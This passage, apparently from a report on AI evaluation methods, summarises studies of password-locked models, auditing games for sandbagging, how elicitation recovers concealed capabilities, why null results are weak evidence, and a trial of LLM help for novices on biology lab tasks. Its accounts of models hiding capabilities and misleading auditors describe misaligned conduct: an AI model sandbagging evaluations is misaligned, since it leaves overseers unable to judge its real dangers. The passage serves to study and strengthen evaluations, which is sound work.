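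In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming tasks, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when it had the password.

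For tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on demonstrations of one kind of problem could also recover hidden performance on other kinds. When the only available demonstrations were poor, but not too poor, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often worked. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may be unreliable when nobody can provide good demonstrations, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts.

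In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by not telling the auditors which models were sandbagging. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd habits to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, a second team had identified one sandbagging model, but it had missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

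The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct answer to a question from the evaluation restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But this sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Training on other tasks did not reliably remove the underperformance. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, recovering a model's full performance may matter more than knowing why the model underperformed.

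Evaluators could plant a capability in several models and count how many their procedure finds, but a precise estimate takes many models. If they find it in all of 10 models, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share they miss is still 26%. To show with the same confidence that they miss less than 5%, they would have to find it in all of 59 models. Taylor and colleagues had ten models in all, including those from a practice round, and say they cannot give statistical guarantees.

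Planted capabilities may also be easier to find than natural ones. A password-locked model has learned one simple rule about when to underperform, while a model that sandbags strategically might resist elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) therefore also used a model trained so that its internal activity, as well as its answers, changes when the password is missing. The test compared the locked model's normal behaviour with its behaviour when the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer. It did not use the password to look for the hidden capability, because a real evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation.

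### Why a null result covers only the elicitation used

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate only for the prompts, tools and training that the evaluators used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. More runs with the original scaffold would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but would not have shown that the model could do better.

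What evaluators can conclude from finding nothing depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, they need to be better at eliciting the model's capabilities than the people who might misuse it, which is more plausible if those people are amateurs than if they work for a well-funded state. Outdoing human attackers may not be enough to rule out harm from a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

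AISI thinks that an argument from inability can be good enough for models with low capabilities, if evaluators show they took proper precautions against sandbagging and poor elicitation. It adds that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach a dangerous threshold. A model that fails at the last step of an attack may need little more than a better prompt to succeed, while one that fails at the first step probably needs much more.

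### A laboratory trial with novices

The same problems affect claims that AI helps people do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, one group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

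The internet group was the control, so its successes are the background for testing the claim that AI helps. Five of its 76 members (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the AI group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

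Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The binomial approach from the test for an excess also shows that the result is weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate. Given 9 successes in total, a split of 4 with AI and 5 without is about 0.4 times as probable if AI doubles the success rate as it is if AI has no effect. Someone who considered the two equally likely before the trial would still give the doubling a probability of about 29% afterward.

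Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and it estimates a different quantity.

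Intermediate steps gave more information than rare completions. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI may therefore have helped people get further without helping enough of them finish in eight weeks.

The trial measured what novices could get from the models after four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped. But more skilled users might have got more out of the same models, and newer models might help novices more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.
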